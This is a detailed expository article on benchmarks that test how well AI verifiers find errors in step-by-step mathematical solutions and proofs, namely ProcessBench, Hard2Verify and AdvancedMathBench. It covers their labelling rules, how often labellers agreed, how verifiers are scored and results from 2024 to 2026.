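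ProcessBench's labels don't include error types, so they don't show how many of the 2,221 faulty solutions contain a false statement and how many only lack a justification.

Step 4 has no label, although its trigonometric identity is true and the step follows from the one before. Some later users fill in such missing labels by the rule that DeepMind used, which treats every step after the first error as incorrect. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) does this, while conceding that the rule may not perfectly reflect real reasoning. The rule labels step 4 incorrect, so a process reward model that rates its valid trigonometry highly looks worse than it should.

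### Doctoral labellers who still hesitated

The team recruited people with doctoral-level expertise in mathematics, who had to pass an examination and complete a tutorial before labelling. Even so, on the harder problems, the labellers reported hesitating whenever they were unsure how to solve the problem, although they only had to check solutions. This slowed them down and made their labels worse.

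Zheng and colleagues responded by giving the labellers the reference solutions and final answers from the original datasets, and explicitly told them to keep checking the model's solution step by step. OpenAI had withheld reference solutions to avoid biasing labellers towards one method. Zheng and colleagues accepted that risk so that labellers could follow the mathematics in problems that doctoral students find difficult.

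As with PRM800K, labellers could infer from a wrong final answer that the solution contained an error. But half the solutions in ProcessBench ended in a right answer and might contain no error, so labellers had to decide when to stop looking for one.

### Three matching answers

Each solution first went to three labellers. If all three named the same step, or all three found no error, their answer became the label. Otherwise the team added a fourth labeller and, if necessary, a fifth, until three answers matched. If no three of the five agreed, the team discarded the solution without adjudication. It discarded about 30% of all solutions.

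Labellers counted as agreeing only if they chose exactly the same step. If two chose step 4, two chose step 5 and one chose step 6, the solution was discarded, even though all five agreed that it was wrong and roughly where the first error was.

For the solutions that remained, Zheng and colleagues report how many labellers it took to get three matching answers:

| Problems | Label | Solutions | Three labellers | Four | Five |
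|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | no error | 193 | 95.9% | 3.6% | 0.5% |
| GSM8K | error | 207 | 66.7% | 21.3% | 12.1% |
| MATH | no error | 406 | 91.9% | 4.7% | 3.4% |
| MATH | error | 594 | 59.4% | 24.4% | 16.2% |
| OlympiadBench | no error | 339 | 85.0% | 9.1% | 5.9% |
| OlympiadBench | error | 661 | 52.8% | 24.1% | 23.1% |
| Omni-MATH | no error | 241 | 80.1% | 13.7% | 6.2% |
| Omni-MATH | error | 759 | 47.8% | 25.6% | 26.6% |

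Labellers agree less on harder problems, but the drop in agreement from correct to faulty solutions is even larger. Faulty solutions to grade-school problems needed a fourth or fifth labeller more often than correct solutions to Olympiad problems did. Part of the reason is that a correct solution has only one right label, "no error", which labellers who tend to miss errors will also choose. When a solution is faulty, labellers who notice a problem can still disagree about where the first error is.

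The consensus rule protects better against misplaced errors than against overlooked ones. Three labellers who misplace an error will often choose different steps and so disagree, but if all three overlook it, they agree on "no error" and the wrong label is accepted at once. The team's one safeguard was to discard solutions that labellers had approved even though the final answer was wrong, which happened in fewer than 1% of cases, mostly on Olympiad-level problems. This check could not catch overlooked errors in solutions whose final answer was right.

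The percentages in the table overstate agreement because they leave out the discarded solutions. The first three labellers agreed on about 66% of all the solutions the team kept. If the team kept about 70% of everything, the first three agreed on only about 46% of the solutions they read. That is surprisingly low for people with doctoral-level training who had the official solution in front of them.

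### How much the difficulty varies

A simple calculation, which is not in the paper, helps to interpret these numbers. Suppose that every labeller finds the right label with probability 0.6, independently of the others, and that wrong answers never coincide. A solution then survives only if at least three of up to five labellers are right:

- The first three are all right: 0.6³ = 0.216.
- Two of the first three are right, and so is the fourth: 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.259.
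- Two of the first four are right, and so is the fifth: 6 × 0.6² × 0.4² × 0.6 = 0.207.

The sum is 0.683, so the team would keep about 68% of the solutions, close to the actual figure of about 70%. But the first three labellers would agree on only 0.216 / 0.683, or 32%, of the solutions kept, while the reported figures run from 48% to 96%. A single level of difficulty can therefore explain the share of solutions the team discarded, but not how often the first three labellers agreed on the rest.

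A mixture of easy and hard solutions fits much better. If labellers are right 95% of the time on half the solutions and 45% on the other half, the same calculation predicts that 70% of solutions are kept and that the first three labellers agree on 67% of those, almost exactly as in ProcessBench. Other mixtures would fit too, and real labellers' mistakes do sometimes coincide, so 95% and 45% are not estimates of anyone's accuracy. But the calculation does show that difficulty must vary greatly from one solution to the next.

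### What happens when disputed solutions disappear

In that mixture, hard solutions make up half of those the labellers read but only 29% of those the team keeps. If solutions that divide experts are also hard for verifiers, the benchmark is noticeably easier than the material it came from. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that discarding solutions may have removed particularly challenging problems and biased the selection, but add that these problems may have been beyond the labellers' abilities.

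Discarding the disputed solutions was better than keeping them with unreliable labels. Some were probably ambiguous rather than hard. A step might be vague enough to read as either a harmless shortcut or a serious gap, or a mistake might begin in one step and become explicit in the next. Removing such cases makes the test fairer without making it meaningfully easier. The overall discard rate does not show how many disputes were of this kind.

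*What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) describes two alternatives to discarding disputed items in language tests: asking models to predict how the labellers' answers are distributed, or accepting any answer that trustworthy labellers support. Predicting a distribution requires many more labels per item. Accepting several answers would have been more practical for ProcessBench, where a solution with two votes for step 4 and two for step 5 could have stayed in the benchmark with either step accepted as the first error.

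The strict rule also left many judgements unused. If every discarded solution went to five labellers, the figures above imply that almost 40% of all judgements were about solutions left out of the benchmark.

*LSR-Ben* (2026), a benchmark of logical and scientific reasoning, uses the same first-error task and also balances sound and faulty solutions, but it has three labellers per item and keeps every item on which a majority agrees. This keeps more of the disputed cases, but two labellers making the same mistake are enough to produce a wrong label, whereas ProcessBench would require three.

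### Faulty reasoning behind right answers

Thanks to the balanced sampling, ProcessBench includes 1,700 solutions with right final answers that experts had read closely. Zheng and colleagues found that many of them contained errors:

| Problems | Solutions with a right answer | Of these, with an error | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 200 | 7 | 3.5% |
| MATH | 500 | 94 | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 500 | 161 | 32.2% |
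| Omni-MATH | 500 | 259 | 51.8% |

Among solutions with a right final answer, the share with unsound reasoning rises with problem difficulty for every model that wrote solutions, and no model is much worse than the others. On the hardest problems, the share is about half.

Some of those 51.8% contain no false statement, because the count includes completeness errors, which are easy to make on Olympiad problems. A model asked for the largest number with some property, for example, may find it without proving that no larger one exists. All the models date from 2024 or earlier and wrote their solutions without the long preliminary reasoning that newer models do, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems, though the pattern across difficulty levels probably holds up better.

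Discarding solutions on which the labellers disagreed may have lowered the percentages. The labellers agreed less readily on flawed solutions than on flawless ones, so a flawed solution with a right answer was probably more likely to be discarded than a flawless one.

The finding casts doubt on automatic step labels based on how often a model's completions reach the right answer. If half the completions that reach the right answer contain an error, a right answer is poor evidence that the earlier steps were sound. Zheng and colleagues offer this as one explanation for the weak results of process reward models trained on such labels. Their other explanation is that the labels depend heavily on the model that writes the completions, and may not carry over to another model's steps.

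### Scoring a verifier with F1

Zheng and colleagues measure two accuracies for each of the four parts of ProcessBench. The first, a, is the share of faulty solutions for which the verifier names exactly the right step. The second, b, is the share of error-free solutions for which it reports no error. The F1 score is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2ab / (a + b).

The harmonic mean, unlike an ordinary average, stays low if either accuracy is low, so a verifier that reports no error in any solution gets zero. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, for example, correctly approved every error-free GSM8K solution but located the error in only 15.5% of the faulty ones. Its ordinary average would be 57.8%, but its F1 score is 26.8.

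A prediction that misses the first error by one step counts as wrong. The overall score is the plain average of the four F1 scores, so the 400 grade-school solutions count as much as the 1,000 from Omni-MATH.

The name F1 can be confusing, because it usually means the harmonic mean of precision (the share of a system's positive verdicts that are right) and recall (the share of true cases that it finds). Some later papers report that kind of F1 on ProcessBench, and their numbers aren't comparable with the original ones.

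### Verifier results from 2024 to 2026

The original test results are now mainly of historical interest. OpenAI's small reasoning model o1-mini had the highest average F1, at 87.9. The best model with downloadable weights, QwQ-32B-Preview, reached 71.5, and OpenAI's GPT-4o reached 61.9. Process reward models did worse. The team's own, trained on PRM800K's human labels, scored 56.5, and the best public one scored 42.1.

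In October 2026, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues tested much newer models, alongside two small verifiers they had trained. A month later, *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) presented a process reward model that judges each step using the steps after it and its own verdicts on the steps before.

| Verifier | Average F1 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.9 | Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues |
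| Claude Fable 5.1 | 84.7 | Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 5 | 84.5 | Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues |
| 4-billion-parameter model trained on PRM800K | 83.0 | Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 79.8 | Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues |
| GPRM, 14 billion parameters | 75.8 | Zhang and colleagues |
| 4-billion-parameter model trained on Lean labels | 74.9 | Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues |

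None of these scores is higher than o1-mini's from 2024, which still tops Zhang and colleagues' comparison table. The scores don't show whether models have become better at checking mathematics, partly because the prompts differed. The original prompt asked for the first wrong paragraph, while the 2026 prompt asked for a verdict on every step and told the model to mark everything after the first error as incorrect. Prompts can affect scores considerably. For example, *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) found that prompts optimised for either ProcessBench or Hard2Verify did not transfer well to the other.

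Another reason is that the remaining mistakes are largely in locating an error rather than detecting one. *OPV* (Wu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) scored the same verdicts in three ways. For gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, F1 was 80.3 when the step had to match exactly, 86.6 when a neighbouring step also counted, and 94.2 when the verifier only had to detect that the solution was faulty. Most of the long-reasoning models tested scored above 90 on that last measure. These F1 scores are calculated from precision and recall, so they aren't comparable with those in the table above.

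Wu and colleagues call this saturation and attribute it to the age of the solutions. They argue that models that don't reason at length before answering make more elementary errors, while newer models make subtler ones. On ProcessBench, giving the strongest verifiers the standard answer made little difference and, if anything, slightly lowered their exact-match scores. On the group's own, harder benchmark, it usually helped, much as reference solutions had helped the human labellers with problems they found difficult.

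Where the first error falls also depends on what a labeller counts as an error. The two small verifiers in the table had the same starting model and training procedure, but the one trained on PRM800K scored 8.1 points higher than the one trained on labels from the proof checker Lean. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues suspect that different rules for missing justifications explain most of the difference. In their Lean-based labels, the first error is the first step that lacks a justification, even if the step is true, while ProcessBench's labellers were told to object only if the missing justification affected the solution's validity. A verifier that has learned the stricter rule will therefore tend to place the first error too early.

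During a longer training run, the number of verdicts that came before the human label rose from 158 to 236 and then to 379. This fits the explanation, but the training data also changed during the run, and Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues say that settling the matter would require an audit of those early verdicts.

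## Hard2Verify: a strict correct-or-incorrect rubric for competition proofs

Most ProcessBench problems have a single final answer, and the models that wrote its solutions date from 2024 or earlier. Pandit and colleagues at Salesforce built Hard2Verify to test verifiers on newer and harder material, mostly open-ended problems such as proofs. They released it in October 2025, and it appeared in the July 2026 proceedings of ACL, a leading conference on language processing. Labellers marked every step of 200 solutions as correct or incorrect under a strict rubric. A correct step had to be free of mistakes, adequately justified and independent of any earlier mistake.

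### Recent problems, and steps marked by the models

The 80 problems come from ten competitions. Almost half (39) are from the 2023 and 2024 shortlists for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), and 12 are from the December 2024 Putnam, a competition for university students in North America. The rest are from the 2025 IMO and from national and European olympiads. All 80 became public in 2024 or 2025, so they were less likely to be in the verifiers' training data. The team left out problems that need a picture.

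OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, all leading models in 2025, each wrote one solution per problem without web search or code. The team then removed solutions with garbled output or only a few long, dense steps, leaving 200 of the original 240. Of these, 78.5% are for open-ended problems, where a verifier can't rely on knowing the final answer.

Pandit and colleagues told the models to put markers around each step as they wrote, so nobody had to divide the text afterwards, as the ProcessBench team had to. But the steps are long. *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of about 2,000 tokens per solution. The 1,860 steps average 9.3 per solution, so each step has about 215 tokens on average, roughly twice as many as in the Olympiad-level parts of ProcessBench. A longer step has more places for a mistake, and one mistake makes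 the whole step incorrect.

### The rubric, rule by rule

Labellers received the official solution to each problem, with a reminder that other approaches could be just as valid. They then checked each step against five rules:

- **Computation.** Every calculation must be right, from simple addition to the value of a trigonometric function.
- **Logic.** Every conclusion must follow from the problem and from earlier steps that are correct.
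- **Theorems.** If a step uses a known theorem or an earlier result, all the conditions of that result must hold, and the step must state and apply its consequence properly.
- **Similar arguments.** If a step claims that something follows "by a similar argument", the labeller must check that it really does.
- **Earlier mistakes.** A step that relies on an incorrect step is incorrect, even if its own reasoning is sound.

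The theorem rule matters because a model can quote a famous result accurately and still misuse it. The intermediate value theorem holds only for continuous functions, so a labeller has to check that the function in the solution is continuous. The rule doesn't settle how fully a solution must show that a theorem's conditions are met. One labeller objected that a model had used a theorem without specifying the estimate it needed.

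The rule on similar arguments allows a model to prove one case in full and then write that a second case follows in the same way. The labeller has to do the omitted work, by checking that the assumptions of the first case also hold in the second and that the reasoning carries over. If it does, the step is correct. OpenAI's labellers would have marked such a step as bad if checking it took pencil and paper.

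The instructions explain the last rule with a deliberately silly example. Step 1 is 1 + 1 = 3. Step 2 adds 5 to that 3 and gets 8. The addition in step 2 is right, but the labeller marks both steps as incorrect.

Labellers also had to record every error "no matter how minor". The rubric therefore gives the same label to a slip that a reader could fix in seconds and a false claim that invalidates the proof.

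### Where to mark a missing case

A proof can fail because of something it leaves out, in which case no step contains the mistake. Suppose a model has to prove that n² + n is even for every whole number n, and writes:

1. If n is even, then n = 2k for some whole number k, and n² + n = 2(2k² + k), which is even.
2. Therefore n² + n is even for every whole number n.

The model's proof omits odd numbers. Both statements are true, but step 2 does not follow from step 1. When a proof missed a case like this, Hard2Verify's labellers marked the last step as incorrect and explained what was missing.

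If the gap was in an intermediate result, labellers marked the step that states the result and any later steps that depend on it. The instructions give the example of a proof about all real numbers in which the model treats positive and negative numbers separately, but proves the positive case only for whole numbers. The labeller marks the step that concludes the positive case.

Step 1 above is correct because it claims something only about even numbers, and proves it. The error therefore falls on the concluding sentence. If step 1 began "Every whole number has the form 2k", it would contain a false statement, and both steps would be incorrect. Both would also be incorrect if it began "It is enough to consider even n", because nothing supports that claim. In each case, the error is first marked at the step that claims more than the solution has shown, which is a sensible principle. OpenAI's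 instructions led to the same result for the solver who forgot x = 0.

The rule is only a convention when a solution stops without stating a conclusion. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues also mark the last step incorrect in such cases. They print a 19-step proof that should end by producing two numbers with a certain property, but the last step only defines S as a sum, and then the proof breaks off. A definition like that can't be false, so the "incorrect" label describes the whole proof. Every other system they tested accepted all 19 steps.

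A bigger problem is that Pandit and colleagues left the rule out of the verifiers' prompts, which cover steps that build on an earlier mistake but not missing cases. A verifier might detect that the proof above ignores odd numbers and mark step 1 as incorrect, because the omission begins there. It would lose points for both steps despite finding the flaw, although its verdict on the whole solution would still be right.

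### Credit for steps after a mistake

Under DeepMind's conversion rule, every step after the first mistake counted as incorrect. Hard2Verify's labellers marked later steps incorrect only if they depended on the mistake. The difference shows in an invented proof that the square of a whole number always leaves a remainder of 0 or 1 when divided by 3.

| Step | All later steps incorrect | Hard2Verify's rule | Error carried forward |
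|---|---|---|---|
| 1. If n = 3k, then n² = 9k², so the remainder is 0 | correct | correct | correct |
| 2. If n = 3k + 1, then n² = 9k² + 3k + 1 | incorrect | incorrect | incorrect |
| 3. This equals 3(3k² + k) + 1, so the remainder is 1 | incorrect | incorrect | correct |
| 4. If n = 3k + 2, then n² = 3(3k² + 4k + 1) + 1, so the remainder is 1 | incorrect | correct | correct |
| 5. The remainder is therefore always 0 or 1 | incorrect | incorrect | correct |

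The middle term in step 2 should be 6k. Step 4 deals with a separate case and doesn't use step 2, so it is still marked correct under Hard2Verify's rule. Step 5 needs all three cases, so it is marked incorrect. Labellers had to work out which steps rely on which, and this is not always obvious in a long proof. *Evaluating Olympiad-Grade Math Reasoning for Salesforce AI Research*, by Turing, the company that supplied the labellers, mentions the difficulty of telling parallel branches from dependent ones. Confusingly, it uses "error-carry-forward" to mean passing the error on to later steps, not giving them credit.

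Pandit and colleagues justify their rule by noting that a competition solution must be right throughout to earn full points. That is a good reason to fail the whole solution, but it doesn't determine how to label the later steps. The proof above fails under all three conventions, because step 2 is incorrect in each and one incorrect step is enough to fail a proof. Olympiad markers also give partial marks. At the IMO, an incomplete solution can earn some of a problem's seven points.

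A better argument for the strict rule is that anything follows from a false mathematical statement. Subtracting 2 from both sides of 1 + 1 = 3 gives 0 = 1, and multiplying that by any number "proves" that the number equals 0. A labeller who gave credit for every valid consequence of a mistake would have to accept all of this. The problem rarely arises in school exams, where the mistake is usually a wrong value in a calculation. A marker can easily imagine that a 20-metre fence is 10 metres long, but imagining that a false theorem is true is much harder because it may contradict other facts that the same proof uses.

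The main argument against the strict rule is that it doesn't distinguish new mistakes from inherited ones. Steps 3 and 5 of the example get the same label as step 2, although fixing one term would repair all three. The number of incorrect steps also depends on where the mistake occurs. In a ten-step proof, a slip in step 2 can make nine steps incorrect, while a slip in the last step affects only one. A developer who used these labels to train a model, with a penalty for each incorrect step, would penalize valid deductions along with the mistake.

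The better choice depends on what the reader wants to do with the proof. A mathematician who plans to use a result from step 5 can use the strict label to check whether the solution has established it. Error carried forward is more useful to a teacher or developer who wants to find where the reasoning went wrong, because it marks only step 2 as wrong.

Other projects have tried to serve both purposes, or to avoid the choice:

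- *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs* (2025) adds a third label. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs* (2025) calls a step an "accumulation error" if it is valid in itself but rests on an incorrect premise.
- *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning about sound recordings, accepts a later step that only restates the current position. A step that uses the earlier error to get further is incorrect, but its label records the type of the original error.
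- *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) discards every step after the first incorrect one, because its correctness would be undefined.

The third label seems to fit Hard2Verify best. It would have kept the strict verdict while showing which steps contained a mistake of their own. It would also have added little work, because labellers already had to trace which steps relied on a mistake and, according to Turing, wrote a short justification for every label.

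### Fifty-two labellers and three rounds of review

Turing provided 52 labellers, of whom 35 had at least a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field. The other 17 had no such degree, and the paper doesn't report how many of the 35 had a doctorate rather than a master's. These figures don't support Pandit and colleagues' description of the group as "PhD-level math experts". Turing's phrase "graduates, postgraduates, and PhDs" fits them better.

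The work began with a pilot in several rounds. The researchers labelled three solutions themselves, went through samples with the labellers and revised the instructions in response to the labellers' questions and comments. The labellers then did the main work in batches, and the researchers spot-checked each batch as it arrived.

Each solution went through one round of labelling and three rounds of review. Labelling took 90 minutes on average and reviewing took 63, with the longest solution taking up to four hours. The 63 minutes appear to cover all three review rounds together, because 153 minutes for each of 200 solutions comes to 510 hours, which matches the reported total of over 500. If each round had taken 63 minutes, the total would have been 930 hours.

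On that reading, a single round of review took about 21 minutes, or a little over two minutes per step, while the first labeller spent almost ten minutes per step. That is enough time to check someone's reasoning and question a doubtful label, but hardly enough to work through an Olympiad proof from the beginning. Pandit and colleagues call the rounds "independent agreement checks" in their introduction, but in their appendix they describe reviews that resolved disagreements. In ProcessBench, by contrast, each labeller gave their own answer and the team compared them.

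Review has an advantage over ProcessBench's consensus rule. Pandit and colleagues do not report discarding any solutions because labellers disagreed, so the hardest cases probably stayed in the benchmark. However, nobody can tell which labels were contested. The paper gives no agreement statistic, neither a kappa nor a simple percentage, and Turing claims "full reviewer alignment" without giving a number. Even the share of labels that reviewers changed would have been useful, although the strict rule would complicate it, since changing one label can change the labels of all the steps that depend on it.

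Labellers could also use the internet, Python, Mathematica and language models, "strictly as assistive aids". Software is good for checking long calculations, but a labeller who relied on a language model could overlook the same mistakes as the verifiers under test. Pandit and colleagues don't report which models the labellers used, or how often.

### Mostly correct steps, mostly faulty solutions

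Labellers marked 1,080 of the 1,860 steps, or 58%, as correct. A much smaller share of solutions was correct throughout. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were fully correct. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had similar shares of correct steps, but GPT-5 wrote more fully correct solutions.

Pandit and colleagues report the verifiers' accuracy separately for correct and faulty solutions, and those percentages imply that 42 of the 200 solutions were fully correct. The 780 incorrect steps therefore belong to the other 158, an average of almost five each. Many of these steps probably inherited an earlier mistake, but the labels don't show how many. The solutions tended to start well and go wrong after a few steps.

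These figures show how often the models' written proofs met a strict standard in 2025, and they do not show what current systems can prove.

### Verifiers that accepted too much

Pandit and colleagues tested 29 verifiers on three tasks: labelling every step, judging the whole solution and finding the first error. Their main measure, Balanced F1, combines a verifier's accuracy on correct and on incorrect items by the same formula as ProcessBench's F1. Six of the verifiers show the pattern on the first task:

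| Verifier | Correct steps accepted | Incorrect steps caught | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.4% | 78.7% | 85.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.2% | 78.6% | 83.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 94.5% | 61.7% | 74.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.5% | 43.7% | 60.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.2% | 14.1% | 24.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 98.4% | 10.1% | 18.4 |

Weaker verifiers accept almost every step, so they do very well on correct steps but miss nearly all the incorrect ones. On the task of finding the first error, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct scored 58.0 on ProcessBench but 2.5 on Hard2Verify. The best process reward model fell from 78.3 to 37.3, even though the team had chosen its cut-off score using half of Hard2Verify's own solutions, which should have helped it.

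In two examples, the labellers caught a mistake in a step that Seed-OSS-36B, a verifier from the Chinese company ByteDance, accepted. In one, Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that an equation holds at a single point and then treated it as true everywhere. In the other, Claude Sonnet 4 divided a proof into cases but left one out.

The verifiers' prompt may explain some of this leniency. Labellers had to check that each step followed from earlier correct steps, but the prompt defined a correct step as one whose content is correct and "logically consistent" with what came before. A true statement without a proof is consistent with the earlier steps but doesn't follow from them, so a verifier that accepts it may be following its prompt. The prompt can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-5 had the same one and still caught almost four fifths of the incorrect steps.

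The form of the question also affected scores. Asking for a verdict on every step and taking the first "incorrect" as the answer raised GPT-5's score for finding the first error from 69.7 to 75.7, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 52.5 to 62.8. Some weaker models scored lower with this method. Pandit and colleagues suspect that labelling each step makes a model check more closely, which helps only if it is capable enough to detect the mistake.

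The researchers also had the three models that wrote the solutions check their own work. For each problem, they compared the percentage of steps the model had got right with the percentage it later judged correctly. The second was usually higher, which they take as a sign that checking is easier than solving. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the two percentages are equal for a verifier that approves every step without reading it, and the second is higher for any verifier that rejects more wrong steps than correct ones.

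### Results from 2026

Newer models have not clearly improved on GPT-5's scores. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the original prompt for labelling steps, and it reached a Balanced F1 of 85.3, just below GPT-5's 85.8. With their own prompt, GPT-5.4 scored 83.9, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 69.5. Opus and Gemini again failed mainly by missing errors. Opus caught 62.5% of the incorrect steps and Gemini caught 56.5%.

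These lower scores don't show that models have become worse at checking proofs, because the prompt also changed. Wang and colleagues told their judges to report only problems they could describe very specifically, which may have led the judges to leave out vaguer doubts about missing justifications. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 74.6 with the original prompt and between 65 and 69 with the new one.

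In October 2026, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues tested how well later models judge whole solutions. They measured balanced accuracy, the arithmetic mean of a verifier's accuracy on correct solutions and its accuracy on faulty ones. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 86.0, GPT-5.6 Sol 85.5, Claude Sonnet 5 83.1 and Claude Opus 5 81.0. GPT-5 had scored 89.7 on the same measure in 2025, but with a different prompt. A small verifier trained on labels from the proof checker Lean scored 72.8, and one trained on PRM800K scored 63.1.

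Small differences on this measure mean little, because only 42 solutions are fully correct. Rejecting one more of them lowers a verifier's balanced accuracy by 1.2 points. The gap between Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol is smaller than that, and the gap between Fable 5.1 and GPT-5 is equivalent to about three such rejections.

Combining several attempts has helped more than using a newer model. Wang and colleagues had three copies of gpt-oss-120b examine each solution and then debate their findings, which raised the score to 82.3. Most of the gain came from pooling, since marking every step that at least one copy had flagged was enough to reach 80.2. A majority vote reached only 67.4 because the copies rarely flagged the same steps. This may also explain why Pandit and colleagues saw no benefit from majority votes among quick judgements by a smaller model.

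Each extra attempt added to a pool can add false alarms. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, pooled eight attempts by GPT-5.4 mini and found about 90% of the incorrect steps. They compared ordinary checking with a method in which the model rewrites the proof as self-contained pieces, each with its own assumptions and conclusion, then checks each piece separately. Both methods found about the same share of incorrect steps, but the rewriting method wrongly flagged 28% fewer steps per proof.

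*The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* describes the same trade-off inside a single model. The researchers made verifiers stricter or more lenient by changing their internal activations at the breaks between paragraphs. When they applied the same change to every solution, stricter verifiers caught more errors but also rejected more correct solutions. They got better results by estimating whether each solution was likely to be correct and adjusting the verifier's strictness accordingly.

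Barkallah and colleagues acknowledge that locating an error is only a proxy for identifying it, since a verifier may flag the right step for the wrong reason. Hard2Verify's binary labels also can't be used to test whether a verifier recognises how serious a mistake is. Wang and colleagues had their judges grade each error as minor, major or fatal, but had to count all three grades as "incorrect" to compare the results with the human labels.

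## AdvancedMathBench: separating fatal errors from repairable ones

In 2026, Kong and colleagues at Shanghai AI Laboratory built AdvancedMathBench. Its labellers distinguish fatal errors, which ruin a proof, from recoverable ones, which a small correction would repair. The benchmark's two parts are ProverBench, a set of 245 problems for models to prove, and VerifierBench, a set of 888 model-written proofs that experts have labelled, for testing verifiers.

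The problems come from undergraduate exams at Chinese universities, textbooks, a student mathematics contest, and doctoral qualifying exams at universities such as Stanford and Tsinghua. The team kept only problems that require a proof or a complete line of reasoning. One of the harder problems is to prove that every smooth complex projective curve of genus one is isomorphic to a cubic curve in the plane. VerifierBench includes 91 proofs for 31 doctoral-level problems that also appear in ProverBench.

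### Proofs on which a verifier wavered

The team looked for proofs that would be informative to label. Several leading models wrote proofs of each problem, and Intern-S2-Preview-35B, a model from the same laboratory, checked each proof several times. The team measured how much the results varied by their entropy. If a share p of the checks accept a proof and the rest reject it, the entropy is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

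With eight checks, for instance, it is 0 if all agree, 0.54 if one differs and 1 if they split evenly. The team dropped problems whose proofs the verifier consistently accepted, and kept plausible proofs on which its verdicts varied. Experts then removed unclear problems and malformed proofs.

This method can miss faulty proofs that the verifier consistently misjudges. If Intern-S2 accepts a faulty proof every time, the proof looks easy and is likely to be excluded, although it contains the kind of error that a verifier should be trained to catch. In an earlier project by some of the same researchers, Wu and colleagues reserved 20% of their labelling for solutions on which their verifier was confident, partly to catch such mistakes. Kong and colleagues do not describe a similar reserve. Their selection also favours faulty proofs, so the share of faulty proofs in VerifierBench does not show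 how often models write them.

### When the first error is harmless

Kong and colleagues reject first-error labels, such as ProcessBench's, because a minor slip often comes before the mistake that matters. Suppose the task is to prove that infinitely many primes leave remainder 1 when divided by 4, as 5, 13 and 17 do. A model writes:

1. Suppose there are only finitely many such primes, and call them p₁, p₂, …, pₙ.
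2. Let N = 4p₁p₂…pₘ + 1.
3. N leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4.
4. N also leaves remainder 1 when divided by any prime on the list, so none of them divides N.
5. N is odd and greater than 1, so it has at least one prime factor, and all its prime factors are odd.
6. Since N leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4, at least one of its prime factors does too.
7. That prime is not on the list, which contradicts step 1.

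In step 2, the last index should be n, not m, but any reader can see what the model meant. Step 6 is false. If 5 were the only prime on the list, N would be 4 × 5 + 1 = 21, which is 3 × 7, and both 3 and 7 leave remainder 3 when divided by 4. A small correction won't fix this, because the usual proof uses a different N and a further theorem about its prime factors.

| Part of the proof | First-error label | AdvancedMathBench |
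|---|---|---|
| Step 2, wrong index | first error | recoverable error |
| Step 6, false claim | nothing | first fatal error |
| Step 7, conclusion | nothing | nothing |
| Explanation | nothing | a comment on both errors |

The first-error label makes it look as if the proof fails because of a misprint. Hard2Verify's rules would mark every step from 2 onwards as incorrect, since those steps all rely on N.

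Wu and colleagues used a simpler remedy. They kept first-error labels but told labellers to skip "flawed but tolerable" steps, meaning those that two or three sentences could correct. Under this rule, labellers would correctly mark step 6 as the first error but would not record the slip in step 2.

### What the labellers recorded

The appendix on labelling defines a fatal error as a flaw that invalidates the overall reasoning or prevents the proof from reaching its conclusion. Its examples include proving only one direction of an equivalence and treating a necessary condition as sufficient. A recoverable error is a local problem, such as a notation slip or a small algebraic mistake, that a minor correction or added justification can fix without changing the main strategy.

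Each record has five fields:

- a comment that explains which parts of the proof work, which fail and why;
- the number of the first fatal error, if there is one;
- the numbers of any recoverable errors before it;
- a flag for cases that nobody can judge, such as a proof paired with the wrong problem;
- a remark that explains any such abnormality.

The main text also mentions suggested corrections, which have no separate field. The team used these corrections to have models repair faulty proofs, and added about 1,200 repaired proofs as correct examples when it trained its own verifier.

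The published example is a model's attempted proof that a circle has the shortest perimeter of all smooth closed curves enclosing a given area. The labeller marked a recoverable error at step 6, where the model mixes up two sign conventions, and a fatal one at step 10. (The record lists these as steps 5 and 9 because it counts from 0.) By step 10 the model has shown that a shortest curve, if one exists, must be a circle. It concludes that the circle is the shortest curve without proving that a shortest one exists. The same reasoning would lead to the false conclusion that 1 is the largest whole number. Every whole number above 1 has a larger square, so if there is a largest whole number, it must be 1.

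The main text and the appendix differ on which errors a labeller must record. In the main text, experts analyse the entire proof and describe all the errors they find. In the appendix, they also inspect the whole proof but record problems only up to the first fatal error, and the fields follow this narrower rule. If a proof has separate fatal errors at steps 6 and 12, the record gives only step 6, unless the labeller mentions the other in the comment. Kong and colleagues have therefore kept a stopping point but moved it to a later, more meaningful error.

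### Labellers, disputes and missing figures

Kong and colleagues call the labellers experts and report that the experts who reviewed the problems and proofs had PhD-level mathematical training. They do not report how many people did the labelling, how many judged each proof or how often they agreed. The 96.7% agreement figure in the paper is for the model that grades verifiers' answers, not for the experts.

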